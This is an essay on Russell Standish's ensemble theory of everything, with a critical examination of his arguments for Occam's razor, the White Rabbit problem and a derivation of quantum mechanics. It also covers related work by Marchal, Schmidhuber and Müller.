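# Russell Standish's "Theory of Nothing" and his work on the Everything list

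## Standish, the Everything list and the idea that every possible world exists

Russell Standish is a computational scientist in Sydney, Australia, who has argued since the late 1990s that every possible world exists. He set out the view in a paper, *Why Occam's Razor*, which he put online in 2000 and published in a physics journal in 2004. He explained it at greater length in a book, *Theory of Nothing* (2006). The paper and the book grew out of the Everything list, an email list that Wei Dai started in 1998 for discussing theories of this kind.

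Standish makes two main assumptions. The first is that everything exists, and the second is that whatever an observer sees must be compatible with that observer being there to see it. A collection of all possible worlds contains no information, much as a library of every possible book is useless until somebody picks out a volume. The more a theory allows, the less it predicts, so a theory that allows everything predicts nothing on its own, which is why the book is called "Theory of Nothing". Standish thinks the second assumption makes prediction possible again. He argues that the requirements for being an observer explain why the world is simple enough for science to succeed and why it obeys quantum mechanics.

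Standish did all this outside his day job. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from the Australian National University in 1990, with a thesis on the statistical mechanics of systems out of equilibrium (a PhD in theoretical physics, according to the author note in his book). He joined the University of New South Wales in 1993 as a parallel programming consultant and directed its High Performance Computing Support Unit from 1997 to 2005. He later held adjunct and visiting professorships in mathematics there while working as a programmer, partly through his own firm. His research was mostly on complexity and on artificial life, meaning populations of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. Smith (2002) described this work in the *Sydney Morning Herald*, in *Revolutionary research sets out to simplify the evolutionary complexities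 of life*. It is still his main subject, and the 2026 entries in *Publications of Russell Standish* are about the complexity of graphs and about diversity.

### Many worlds and larger ensembles

The idea that many worlds exist entered physics through quantum mechanics. An electron can be in a combination of states, and the equation for its behaviour never selects one of them, yet a measurement gives a single result. Textbooks add a special rule for measurement. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. In what physicists now call the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs, each in its own branch, and the experimenter branches too. Each copy of the experimenter sees one result, and nobody could have predicted which one "she" would see.

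The members of the Everything list were considering a larger collection of worlds than the quantum branches. The quantum branches all obey the same laws, whereas a collection of everything also includes worlds with other laws or with none. In *Re: zombie wives*, a message to the list, Standish (1999) warned against confusing the two. He placed us in the quantum multiverse, a portion of the larger collection that has time in it.

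A second ingredient is the anthropic principle. Its weak form requires physical reality to be consistent with our existence as conscious beings, and its strong form says that reality is the way it is because we exist. The principle constrains physics surprisingly tightly, and Standish names two main explanations. Either God made the universe to suit life, or there are many universes with different constants and laws, and we can be aware only of one that suits us. The second explanation is an ensemble theory, which explains our world as a member of a collection of equally real worlds. Standish regards the weak and strong forms as equivalent in such a theory. This makes sense, since if all the candidate worlds exist, the requirement of consistency with our existence selects the physics we see.

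The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 1998 that every self-consistent mathematical structure exists physically. According to Standish, Tegmark also argued that any self-aware beings should be able to discover at least the most basic of these structures, and that humans have probably not missed any equally basic ones.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a different proposal a year earlier, using programs instead of structures. It relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program. In Schmidhuber's ensemble, every program that eventually halts on such a machine has physical existence, and some of their outputs contain observers. The choice of machine hardly matters, because a short translating program lets one universal machine run programs written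 for another. The machine itself doesn't have to exist either. Programs are finite strings of bits that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a list of the whole numbers already generates the ensemble.

A dovetailer runs all programs by switching between them after each step and starting new ones as it goes. If it ran them one after another, a program that never halts would prevent all later ones from starting.

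Standish argues that Tegmark's ensemble is contained in Schmidhuber's, because one can write the axioms of a mathematical structure as a string of bits and its rules of inference as a program that lists all the theorems. In a footnote he concedes that this covers only the part of mathematics made up of formal systems whose theorems a program can list. A program that lists theorems forever does not halt, so the argument suits Schmidhuber's wider, later ensemble (2000), which admits non-halting programs, better than his original one. Schmidhuber's ensemble is also a member of Tegmark's, because it is itself a mathematical structure. Standish's own ensemble consists of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, which he calls descriptions, and it needs no machine to generate it.

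All these theories need a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets as length does to segments of a line. With infinitely many worlds, dividing the number of orderly worlds by the total cannot give the probability that an observer is in an orderly one.

### Marchal's argument from computation

Bruno Marchal, who worked in Brussels, came to the subject from the philosophy of mind. His universal dovetailer dates from 1991, well before Tegmark's and Schmidhuber's papers. He starts from computationalism, the view that a mind is only a computational process. Anyone who would let a doctor replace their dying brain with a suitably programmed computer, and expect to survive, has accepted computationalism.

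In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) summarises what Marchal draws from this. A computer program is easy to copy, so suppose a technician copies a person who is a program and starts one copy in a red room and the other in a green one. Beforehand, the question of which colour the person will see has no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the procedure, because both copies continue the same person. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. Everett's experimenter is in a very similar position, because a process that is deterministic as a whole appears to the experimenter to involve chance.

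If computationalism is true, a dovetailer that runs every program produces every possible experience somewhere in its run. Any one state of mind occurs in infinitely many programs, which agree up to the present and then diverge, so there is no fact about which program a given observer "is". How strongly the observer should expect each continuation depends on its measure. The hardware doesn't matter, because the minds inside could not tell whether the dovetailer ran on silicon, gears or pebbles moved around a grid. Marchal concludes that physics as we observe it must follow from the properties of computation, which in turn follow from arithmetic. He calls this the reversal, since physics usually comes first and minds later.

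Standish adopted part of this. One of his assumptions is that all possible outcomes exist and each observer finds itself with one as if at random. He describes this assumption as related to Marchal's indeterminacy.

### Standish on the list

Standish was active in the discussion by 14 July 1999, when he wrote to the list that he had been "thinking some more" about physical laws and about Wei Dai's question of what measure to apply to different universes, so this was probably not his first contribution. The message survives in Alastair Malcolm's reply, *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999), sent the same evening. Standish (1999) answered in the same thread on 15 July, and Malcolm (1999) wrote again on 17 July. Standish later credited this exchange with his solution to the White Rabbit problem, the question of why, if all worlds exist, ours does not suddenly turn disorderly.

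Six weeks later he was arguing with Jacques Mallah, then a graduate student, about how an observer should reason about being one among many. The dispute was still going the next summer, when Standish (2000) raised it in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's doctoral thesis. In *Why Occam's Razor* Standish thanks ten members of the list, among them Wei Dai, Hal Finney, Malcolm and Mallah. Marchal and Schmidhuber, who each proposed a different ensemble, are also on it, so Standish was discussing his ensemble with them as he developed it.

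Standish says that most of the ideas in *Theory of Nothing* had come up on the list. The list's discussions had become technical and relied heavily on earlier ones, so newcomers needed something like an FAQ, but nobody found the time to write one. He wrote the book partly to fill this gap with an accessible summary of the debates, and also to connect the subject with the wider philosophical literature.

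The list is still active, though its subject has drifted. Its Google Groups page, *Everything List*, showed 5,812 conversations in mid-January 2026. John Clark had started nearly all of the most recent thirty, mostly on AI news, technology and American politics, with an occasional thread on quantum physics. Standish's name did not appear beside any of them, but the page does not name every participant in long threads, so he may still post.

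### The paper and the book

*Why Occam's Razor* appeared in *Foundations of Physics Letters* four years after Standish first put it online. The final text cites work from as late as 2002, so he must have kept revising it in the meantime. An anonymous reviewer pointed him to a book by Günther Ludwig on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Ludwig's axioms were very close to Standish's, but Ludwig justified them quite differently.

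The book had no such filter. Standish published it through Booksurge, a print-on-demand company, and also gives it away as a PDF. Lennart Nilsson translated it into Swedish as *Teorin om Ingenting*. A reader, Austin Torney, responded with a poem about Borges's library and a little hut next door that supposedly holds the same information, and an anonymous author contributed a piece of fiction. The book otherwise received little attention. Neither it nor the paper seems to have set off a debate in the journals, so the best place to start looking for objections is the list itself.

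### Later work on Marchal's ideas

Standish also did much to make Marchal's work available in English. He and Kim Jones translated Marchal's *The Amoeba's Secret*, an intellectual autobiography that begins with a child's discovery that amoebas are invisible and, in effect, immortal. According to the translators' account on Standish's website, Marchal won a prize from the newspaper *Le Monde* for his doctoral work at Lille, and *Le Monde* commissioned the book for the publisher Grasset. Marchal then lost the prize, for reasons not given, and Grasset never published the book. The English paperback came out in 2014, followed by a free edition under an open licence, *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023). The book is supposed to be the most accessible introduction to Marchal, but the blog post *The Amoeba's Secret by Bruno Marchal* (2025) describes parts of it, such as chapter 8, as beyond comprehension.

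Standish's 2016 paper, which his publication list shows without a journal, deals with a gap in the dovetailer argument. The physical universe may be too small, or may end too soon, to run a dovetailer as far as the first conscious program. In that case the hardware matters, because it determines which minds exist. Marchal calls a universe with enough resources "robust". For universes that lack them, he uses his 1988 argument about a film.

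Marchal imagines an artificial brain made of a network of parts in a glass plate, which signal to one another with light. A camera films the network during a conscious episode. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film back onto the plate, so that each part lights up exactly when it did before. The plate goes through the same physical states, so a materialist who ties experience to physical activity has to say that the experience is the same too. Once all the connections are cut, the plate contributes nothing, and Marchal can remove it, along with the lamp behind the film. That leaves a strip of film moving through a projector, and since motion is relative, a still film with an observer moving past it would produce the same experience. Whether anyone is conscious would then depend on whether an observer is moving, which is absurd.

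The obvious reply is that a replay is not a computation. Programs that compute "x and y" and "x or y" give the same output whenever x and y agree, but they are different programs because they would have behaved differently had x and y differed. A film would have shown the same thing regardless. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already addressed this reply in 1989, in a similar argument about a machine called Olympia, which replays the recorded states of a thinking machine called Klara. He attached a spare Klara to every step of the recording, ready to take over if the state ever departed from it. The state never does, so the spares never move, yet if the reply is right, connecting them should make Olympia conscious.

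Standish objects that the spares do move in a quantum multiverse. In some branches the inputs differ or noise upsets the machine, and a spare Klara takes over, so the absurdity goes away. But he does not think this helps materialism much. He argues that a multiverse is robust because every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. In a robust universe the original dovetailer argument applies, and the hardware again explains nothing. The conflict remains for someone who believes in a single, limited world. Standish takes the success of the anthropic principle as evidence that experience depends on the physical world, so he concludes that this person must give up computationalism.

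The weakest step is probably the claim that the multiverse is robust, which Standish covers in only a couple of sentences. Standish points out that Maudlin's argument also relies on an unstated assumption, that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. Colin Klein objected in 2015 that Olympia receives the results of Klara's computation from outside, so it is not the kind of computation on which a computationalist would expect consciousness to depend. Standish's own doubt about the film is that the experience belongs to the original run of the brain, which the film had to come from, and that playing the film later does not attach the experience to a new time and place.

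A reader who accepts the reversal still needs the measure, because without it nobody can say which experiences are typical. Standish sketches one in an appendix. He groups programs that are equivalent over a given number of initial steps, including in what they would have done with other data. A group's weight is a sum over all programs that eventually carry out a computation in it. Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Restricted to conscious programs, this would give a measure over observers' states of mind. Standish holds that the result does not depend on the choice of universal machine or dovetailer. The hard part is identifying the conscious programs, and the definition gives no test for them.

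## Why a world drawn from all descriptions should look simple

The measure that Standish sketched for Marchal's theory starts from programs, but his own ensemble starts from every infinite string of 0s and 1s, whether or not any program could produce it. He wants to use this ensemble to explain why Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, works. Physicists often prefer a theory for its simplicity before they test it, and the simpler theory predicts well surprisingly often. Standish argues that this happens because simple worlds take up more of the ensemble than complicated ones.

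All the strings have equal weight. Since there are infinitely many, each string has probability zero, and only sets of strings can have a positive probability. The strings that begin with a given run of n bits make up 2^-n of the whole, the same as the probability of producing that run with n tosses of a fair coin. There are as many strings as real numbers, so a dovetailer can list only their finite beginnings, and Standish assumes that the strings exist.

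An observer reads a string from the start and gives it a meaning. Standish represents this by a function O, the observer map, which assigns each string a whole number that labels its meaning. O has to be computable, and it has to stop after a finite number of bits, because an observer who never finished interpreting would never experience anything. He also describes the observer as a machine that reads one bit at a time. Its internal state at any moment is the meaning of what it has read so far.

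Once O has stopped, the remaining bits make no difference. All strings with the same beginning then have the same meaning, and different beginnings may share a meaning too. The total share of strings with the meaning s is

P(s) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all prefixes p that the observer reads as s,

where |p| is the number of bits in the prefix. The complexity of s is C = -log2 P(s). For strings of a fixed length L, of which w have the same meaning, this becomes C = L - log2(w).

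With 10-bit strings, of which there are 1,024, the numbers are easy to check:

| Bits that settle the meaning | Strings with that meaning (w) | Share of all strings | Complexity (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 128 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 1/128 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 |

An observer given one of these strings at random is 16 times as likely to find the 3-bit meaning as the 7-bit one. If a second prefix, 4 bits long, also has the 3-bit meaning, the class grows by 64 strings and its complexity falls to about 2.4 bits.

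Complexity in this sense depends on the observer. In *The importance of the observer in science*, Standish gives the example of a message in English, which is informative to an English speaker but gibberish to someone who doesn't know the language. He thinks this matters little in practice, because two observers who classify things the same way will agree on how complex they are. He adds the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were randomly sampled from all observers, and concludes that we should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that can contain observers.

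### Everything and Nothing

For the whole ensemble, w equals 2^L, so C = L - L = 0. Standish calls this the zero information principle and describes the complete set as "ontologically equivalent to Nothing".

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support the choice of equal weights, because any measure gives the whole set a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. If the bits came from a biased coin that shows 1 nine times out of ten, the whole set would still have zero complexity, but an observer should expect to see quite different things.

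The choice of two symbols matters less. Rewriting strings of three symbols as strings of two, like converting a number to another base, keeps equal weights equal. But a cleverer recoding also turns the biased coin's strings into evenly weighted ones, as long as the observer map O changes to match. Whether the weights are equal therefore depends on the code, and nobody can judge the measure without also knowing O.

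Sequences of symbols with a probability rule are also something, even if the total contains no information. Standish is more careful in the later paper, where he writes that assuming all bitstrings is a minimal assumption, "on a par with assuming that nothing exists". One could paraphrase the assumption as "there are no constraints". This is easier to defend than the claim that Everything and Nothing are literally identical.

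### White Rabbits

If all strings have equal weight, an observer whose string has been perfectly regular so far should expect the regularity to break. When a law determines the next k bits, only one of the 2^k possible continuations obeys it, so its probability is 2^-k. For 20 bits that is less than one in a million. The regular past doesn't improve the odds, just as a thousand heads in a row don't change the odds of a fair coin's next toss. The philosopher John Leslie called this the failure of induction, and members of the Everything list called it the White Rabbit problem.

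The answer Standish worked out with Malcolm depends on how observers treat disorder. Nearly all the lawless continuations are patternless, and an observer does not experience patternless bits as a strange event. Evolution has made us fast at recognising patterns and tolerant of errors. An animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock in time to run away, without being fooled by a little camouflage. It processes a limited number of bits and ignores the rest. Every short description therefore has a "cloud" of random variants around it that the observer reads in the same way, treating their disorder as noise.

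A rabbit in a waistcoat is different because it has a pattern, so the bits would have to encode something meaningful that doesn't belong there. Standish's example is a fire-breathing dragon that forms out of the air. He argues that this would require encoding the states of some 10^30 molecules, which takes vastly more information than a short specification of the big bang and the laws of physics.

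This figure is much too high by his own definition, because an observer would call a vast number of different arrangements a dragon, and all of them count towards w. A description doesn't have to list molecules either, since a video game can draw a dragon from a few megabytes of data. The conclusion still holds, because even one megabyte is 8 million bits, and 2 to the power of minus 8 million is negligible. Small anomalies need far fewer bits. A lamp going out for no reason might need only a few dozen, so Standish has to rely on observers dismissing such things as noise.

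Schmidhuber dealt with the problem by giving up equal weights. His speed prior, from 2000, gives more weight to worlds that a computer can produce quickly with a short program. Of two programs of equal length, the one that takes twice as long to run contributes about half as much. Patternless data get very little weight because no short program produces them, but data that only look random may come from a short, fast one. Schmidhuber therefore predicts that apparent randomness in nature, such as the timing of radioactive decay, is the output of an algorithm. In Standish's ensemble, nearly every string is random in the strict sense that no program shorter than the string can produce it, so there would usually be no algorithm to find. Discovering one behind radioactive decay would be strong evidence for Schmidhuber's view, though failing to find one would prove little.

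According to Standish, a given machine generates the world in Schmidhuber's theory, and Occam's razor follows from that machine's limited resources. In Standish's own theory, it follows from the limited resources of the observer.

### How much depends on the observer map

Standish's argument seems to have attracted no detailed published criticism, so the objections below come from comparing his definitions with one another.

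Simple worlds are more probable by definition, because P(s) is the size of a class and its complexity C is minus the logarithm of P(s). The substantive claim is that lawful worlds form the large classes for observers like us, but one of Standish's own examples makes this doubtful. He notes that a human sees all random strings as much the same jumble. The class of jumbles has a probability close to one and, for a human, a complexity close to zero. A human drawing strings from the ensemble should therefore expect to see static, and only rarely a lawful world.

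In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish uses a theorem about universal machines to connect his complexity measure C with the usual notion of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. If O is a suitable universal Turing machine, then by the theorem C equals the Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. In that case the string acts as a program and its meaning is the world that the program computes, so a world with short laws is likely.

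But a universal machine runs forever on some programs, while Standish requires O to halt on every string. This requirement puts a fixed limit on how many bits O ever reads. Suppose there were no limit. Then for every length, there would be a prefix of that length after which O had not halted. One could choose a first bit that begins arbitrarily long prefixes of this kind, then a second, and so on, building an infinite string on which O never halts, which contradicts the requirement. With a limit of N bits, O can distinguish at most 2^N meanings, none with a complexity above N. An observer with such a limit is a reasonable description of a brain, but the theorem does not apply to it.

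An observer of this limited kind sorts data into categories instead of running programs. Its world stays orderly because it treats almost any new data as more of the same. But bits that an observer ignores can neither confirm nor break a law, and physicists do not ignore them. The measured magnetic moment of the electron agrees with theory to about twelve digits, or some 40 bits. If those bits were random, the chance of such agreement would be about one in a trillion.

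Standish could drop the requirement and say that strings on which O never stops contain no observer. O could then be a universal machine, short laws would generate long stretches of orderly experience, and the theorem would apply. But the observer would then turn short codes into whole worlds, as Schmidhuber's machine does, and Standish's claim to need no interpreter of the ensemble would be much weaker.

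His formal condition for tolerance of errors also requires each connected component of the set of strings with a given meaning to be "dense, ie have nonzero measure". No observer could meet this condition under the usual notion of nearness, where strings are close if they agree for a long initial stretch. Any two different bitstrings differ at some position, and sorting all strings by the bit at that position separates the two. Every connected component is therefore a single string, which has measure zero. Dense sets needn't have nonzero measure either. For example, every interval of the number line contains fractions, but the fractions have a total length of zero.

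He presumably meant that changing a few of the bits should seldom change the meaning. This requirement is sensible, but Standish himself notes that Turing machines generally don't meet it, since one wrong bit usually produces a wildly different result. He models a robust observer on artificial neural networks instead. So he needs an observer that behaves like a universal machine to explain why simple laws are likely, but a very different one to explain why we never see White Rabbits.

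He also assumes O rather than deriving it. Evolution can produce observers who are good at detecting lions only where lions and rocks keep their shapes for millions of years, so he already assumes an orderly world when he appeals to evolution. At most, his argument shows that orderly worlds and pattern-seeking observers are compatible.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) gives an elementary proof of a version of Occam's razor from explicit assumptions, and credits the result to Schmidhuber. It assumes that we live in a multiverse of all computable universes and that our location in it is random. A program for an observer's experience then consists of a program for a universe and a specification of a place in it. Among programs up to some maximum length, a shorter universe program leaves more bits to specify the place, so more of the programs share that universe.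 The simplest theory that fits past observations is therefore the most likely to predict correctly. The lawfulness comes from admitting only computable universes, the restriction Standish hoped to avoid.

### The Occam catastrophe

If the argument works, it appears to imply that we should see the simplest possible world, which is blank or consists of one endlessly repeated bit. Nothing could live in such a world. Standish calls this problem the Occam catastrophe. His remedy is the anthropic principle, which excludes worlds too simple to contain observers.

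For most physicists the principle is trivially true, since brains are physical objects and the world has to contain whatever they need. Standish can't use this argument, because he accepts that his position is a form of idealism, in which appearances come first and the physical world is what observers make of their strings. Nothing in the definition of O places the observer inside the world it sees. He asks why we don't spend our lives dreaming a reality that has nothing to do with us, and the theory so far doesn't explain why we don't.

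He infers that consciousness must require self-awareness. A self-aware observer must find itself within the world it observes, so that world must be complex enough to contain it. Our universe would then have the lowest complexity that allows conscious life. For support, he cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991), in which self-awareness also has a large role, though he doesn't endorse Dennett's theory as final.

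Standish infers the premise because it would repair a false prediction. Scientists can legitimately do this when they have some other way to test the new premise, but nobody yet has a theory of consciousness that would permit such a test. The premise may also be too weak. Somebody who dreamed of an empty grey room and thought "I am bored" would be self-aware without observing a body, a planet or any physics. Standish needs the stronger claim that observers must be able to see the mechanism that produces them.

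The claim about minimum complexity is also hard to assess. The enormous size of the universe doesn't count against it, because short laws can generate any number of galaxies. The muon, a heavy and short-lived relative of the electron, is more of a problem, since life has no known need for it. Standish would have to maintain that no simpler set of laws without muons could support life.

### Müller's theory without an observer map

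Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has developed a theory with a similar aim and much more developed mathematics. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) also starts from observers and assumes no external world. An observer's state is a finite string of bits that contains everything in its memory, conscious or not, and everything it is observing. The basic quantity is P(y|x), the chance that an observer in state x will next be in state y.

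Müller's single postulate is that these chances follow algorithmic probability, which gives higher probability to whatever has a shorter description. The shorter the description of y given x, the more likely y is to come next. This chance is objective and does not depend on what the observer believes. An insect walking towards the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is incapable of expecting one.

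Under such a measure, past observations are evidence about future ones. If an observer has seen n 1s in a row, the next bit in Standish's ensemble is a 0 with probability one half. Under algorithmic probability, a program that prints 1s forever is very short, whereas a program that switches to 0 after exactly n steps must also encode n, which usually takes at least log2(n) bits. For most n, the chance that the next bit is a 0 is therefore at most about 1/n, up to a constant factor. Müller proves the far more general result that, in the long run, an observer's experiences look as if they came from an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws.

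This solves the White Rabbit problem without appealing to what observers ignore or defining meanings. But Müller builds simplicity into his postulate, whereas Standish tried to derive it from equal weights. Müller defends this choice by saying that algorithmic probability uses only the structure of computation, which is there as soon as anyone reasons logically. His guarantee also concerns the long run and gives no time by which an observer should expect order.

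The Occam catastrophe is less pressing for Müller because he asks only what follows from a given state. He starts with an observer who already has a rich memory, so he does not have to explain why we aren't something simpler. He also claims less about physics than Standish does. He recovers some basic features of quantum theory, and says his approach will not help in the search for a theory of quantum gravity.

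Müller applies the theory to cases where physics gives no clear guidance. Some cosmological models predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form from random fluctuations, with false memories, and soon vanish. If they outnumber ordinary people, it seems that each of us should expect to be one. Müller (2024) answers in *Algorithmic idealism* that you should never bet on it, however many there are. In his theory, what you are likely to experience next depends on your present state, not on how many copies of it exist, and an orderly continuation is more likely than a sudden dissolution because it is easier to compress.

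He also describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her afterwards. She asks whether she will really wake up in the simulation. Her doctor replies that she already knows all the facts, namely that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running later. Müller thinks her question has an answer, which depends on how compressible the simulated states are, given her present one. No outsider could check the answer, because the simulated patient would report having woken up in either case. Müller proposes testing his theory indirectly, by arguing that if it makes correct predictions in ordinary physics, we have reason to trust it about simulations too.

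That test has made little progress so far, and at least one supporter of the theory has become more careful. A revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a separate article on Müller's approach, withdraws several claims. The original had presented proposed solutions as established results, identified algorithmic probabilities too directly with quantum ones, and drawn conclusions about personal identity that do not follow from the postulates. The revision describes algorithmic idealism as an active research program rather than a settled solution.

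## Deriving quantum mechanics from the act of observation

Newton's laws are simple but not quantum, and a world that followed them would have been easier to understand. Standish therefore needs a second argument to explain why an observer in the ensemble of descriptions finds quantum mechanics.

A textbook typically starts from postulates like these:

1. A physical system has a state, which one can write as a list of numbers, its amplitudes, with one for each possible result of a measurement. Amplitudes may be complex numbers, which involve i, the square root of -1.
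2. The states belong to a Hilbert space, in which one can add states, multiply them by numbers and work out lengths and angles, as with arrows on paper.
3. Each measurable quantity has its own set of perpendicular directions in this space, one for each result.
4. The probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude (the Born rule). After the measurement, the state points in the direction of the result.
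5. Between measurements, the state follows Schrödinger's equation. The change is linear, so a sum of two states turns into the sum of what each would have become. It is also unitary, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

These postulates work extremely well, but the physicists who proposed them did not derive them from anything deeper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Theory Rebuilt From Simple Physical Principles* (2017), Max Born's rule was an intuitive guess, and Schrödinger's equation had no rigorous derivation either. In *Why Quantum Mechanics?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks why nature uses complex amplitudes, unitary changes, the Born rule and the tensor product rule for combining two systems into one.

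Standish claims to derive the usual postulates apart from the correspondence principle, a recipe for turning classical quantities such as momentum into quantum ones. He starts with many possibilities and tries to arrive at quantum theory, whereas physicists normally start with quantum theory and then debate whether to interpret it as describing many worlds.

### Time, projection and evolution

His TIME postulate is that every observer experiences an ordered sequence of observer moments, which are its states of knowledge at particular times. His reason is that a computing machine needs time to separate one state from the next. He requires observers only to exist in time, not to be capable of universal computation.

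Standish's PROJECTION postulate, which resembles Marchal's first-person indeterminacy, is that all possible outcomes exist and each observer finds itself with one as if at random. He also assumes the ordinary axioms of probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, something is certain to happen, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive results add up. If a series of ever smaller events shrinks to nothing, their probabilities shrink to zero.

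He defends PROJECTION by appealing to evolution. The simplest descriptions are the most likely, but he thinks an observer probably needs a complex world, so a simple process has to produce the complexity. Evolution does this through variation, selection and inheritance. Standish finds the same three ingredients in physics as an observer sees it. The many outcomes provide variation, selection happens when the observer finds itself with one of them, and the laws that carry the result into the next moment provide inheritance.

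The analogy is loose. In biology, some variants leave more descendants than others, whereas under PROJECTION every possible experience has an observer and no outcome displaces another. Evolution also isn't the only simple source of complexity. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, produces complicated patterns without chance or selection. Even if the analogy holds, it requires only variation, which classical randomness would supply.

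### The derivation

Standish writes ψ for the ensemble of possibilities open to an observer at some moment. An observation divides it into smaller ensembles ψ_a, one for each result a, with measures μ_a that add up to 1. He defines a projection as the operation that keeps only the part of ψ with a given result. Adding the projections for two different results gives the operation that keeps both parts, so at this stage the plus sign only means "or".

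Next he needs to multiply ensembles by numbers. The probabilities of two results that exclude each other add up, and in the paper he assumes that the same formula holds when the results overlap or are identical. This gives

P(mψ_A + nψ_B) = mP(ψ_A) + nP(ψ_B)

for any whole numbers m and n. The total can exceed 1, so he no longer treats it as the probability of a result. He interprets it as the measure of m observers who look for A and see it, together with n observers who look for B and see it. Observers can choose what to measure, so the coefficients describe how those choices are distributed. He then argues that the most general measures take complex values, so m and n can be complex as well. Appendix D of *Theory of Nothing* has a revised version of the derivation, which also gets its coefficients by counting observers.

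The ensembles now form a vector space, but it has no lengths or angles yet. Standish supplies them with an inner product that he defines from the probabilities:

⟨φ, ξ⟩ = the sum of φ_a* ξ_a P(ψ_a) over all results a.

Here φ_a and ξ_a are the coefficients of two states, and the star reverses the sign of the part containing i. The formula is correct in the book but misprinted in the paper. Under this definition, the ensembles for different results are perpendicular, and the squared length of ψ_a is the probability of a.

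A Hilbert space must also be complete, meaning that every sequence of states that get closer and closer together has a limit inside the space. Standish derives completeness from the axiom about shrinking events.

He describes change over time with dψ/dt = H(ψ), where H gives the rate of change. He assumes continuous time to match the usual theory, though he says a version with discrete steps is possible. He also assumes that each ψ_a obeys the same equation as the whole, because observing a system doesn't change its physics. From this he concludes that H is linear. Something must happen at every moment, so the squared length of ψ has to stay at 1. H must then be i times a Hermitian operator (the kind that represents energy in Schrödinger's equation), so the evolution is unitary.

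### A loaded coin

The checks that follow come from working through the equations themselves.

Suppose a measurement has two results, with probabilities 0.36 and 0.64. In Standish's inner product these are the squared lengths of ψ_1 and ψ_2, so their lengths are 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing each by its length gives two perpendicular states of length 1, e_1 and e_2, and

ψ = 0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2.

The amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 were square roots of the probabilities to begin with, so squaring them automatically gives the right probabilities, as the Born rule requires. The same calculation works for a loaded coin that comes up heads 36% of the time, even though a coin is not a quantum system. Any classical probability distribution produces a Hilbert space in this way.

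The difference appears only with a second, incompatible measurement. Let its two directions be e_1 + e_2 and e_1 - e_2, each divided by √2 so that its length is 1. The first amplitude is then (0.6 + 0.8)/√2, or about 0.99, and its square is 0.98.

| State | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2 | 36% / 64% | 98% / 2% |
| 0.6e_1 - 0.8e_2 | 36% / 64% | 2% / 98% |
| e_1 in 36% of cases, e_2 in the rest | 36% / 64% | 50% / 50% |

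The minus sign makes no difference to the first measurement but reverses the odds for the second. Anyone deriving quantum mechanics has to explain where the second measurement comes from.

Standish's example is an electron's spin, which gives one of two results, up or down, along whatever axis the experimenter chooses. The sum and the difference of the "up" and "down" states give the same results along the vertical axis but always give opposite results along a horizontal one. He uses this to explain how an observer could have a measure of -1, which makes no sense as a number of people. He says measures that aren't positive correspond to observers who chose a measurement incompatible with the first.

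This explanation borrows the horizontal measurement from quantum mechanics. All the projections Standish has defined select results of a single measurement, and by his own equation any two of them have the same effect in either order, which isn't true of the projections for vertical and horizontal spin. So his construction contains no incompatible measurements until he interprets the minus sign as one. *An Information-Geometric Reconstruction of Quantum Theory, I*, by the physicist Philip Goyal (2008), derives the quantum formalism from several premises and openly includes among them complementarity, the fact that some measurements exclude one another.

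Counting observers doesn't produce amplitudes either. With a fair die, the chance of rolling an even number is 1/2, and so is the chance of rolling at least 4. The chance of one or the other is 2/3, because 4 and 6 satisfy both conditions. Standish's formula gives 1, which is the correct average number of successes if one person bets on each, but this is ordinary arithmetic and involves no interference. In the two-outcome case, doubling the coefficient of ψ_1 gives 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 by the counting formula and 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 by the inner product. Because these results differ, the coefficients can't be numbers of observers in one equation and amplitudes in the other.

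Gleason's theorem offers a better-supported route to the Born rule. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that, in a Hilbert space of three or more dimensions, the Born rule is the only consistent way to assign probabilities to all directions, provided that the probability of a direction doesn't depend on which other results the experiment allows. Standish could use this theorem, but only after showing that directions such as e_1 + e_2 represent possible observations. In *Born Again! The Born Rule as a Feature of Superposition* (2025), David Ellerman also obtains the Born rule by extending probability theory, explicitly adding "superposition events" to the ordinary kind.

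Allan Randall (2014) was similarly cautious in a doctoral thesis on attempts to derive the Born rule from the viewpoint of observers inside the quantum wavefunction. He judged the existing attempts unsuccessful or only partly successful, and argued that they depended on the nature of human observers and so were not purely logical proofs.

Standish has a better case for linearity over time. If nonlinear terms made the branches affect one another, an observer's past results might not stay settled. He mentions that the physicist Steven Weinberg tried to construct a nonlinear quantum mechanics and had great difficulty making it consistent with causality. But saying that each branch evolves as if the others were absent is very nearly the same as saying that the evolution is linear. In the abstract of another version of the paper, *Why Ockham's Razor?*, Standish claims only that quantum mechanics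 is "the most general linear theory" compatible with the anthropic principle.

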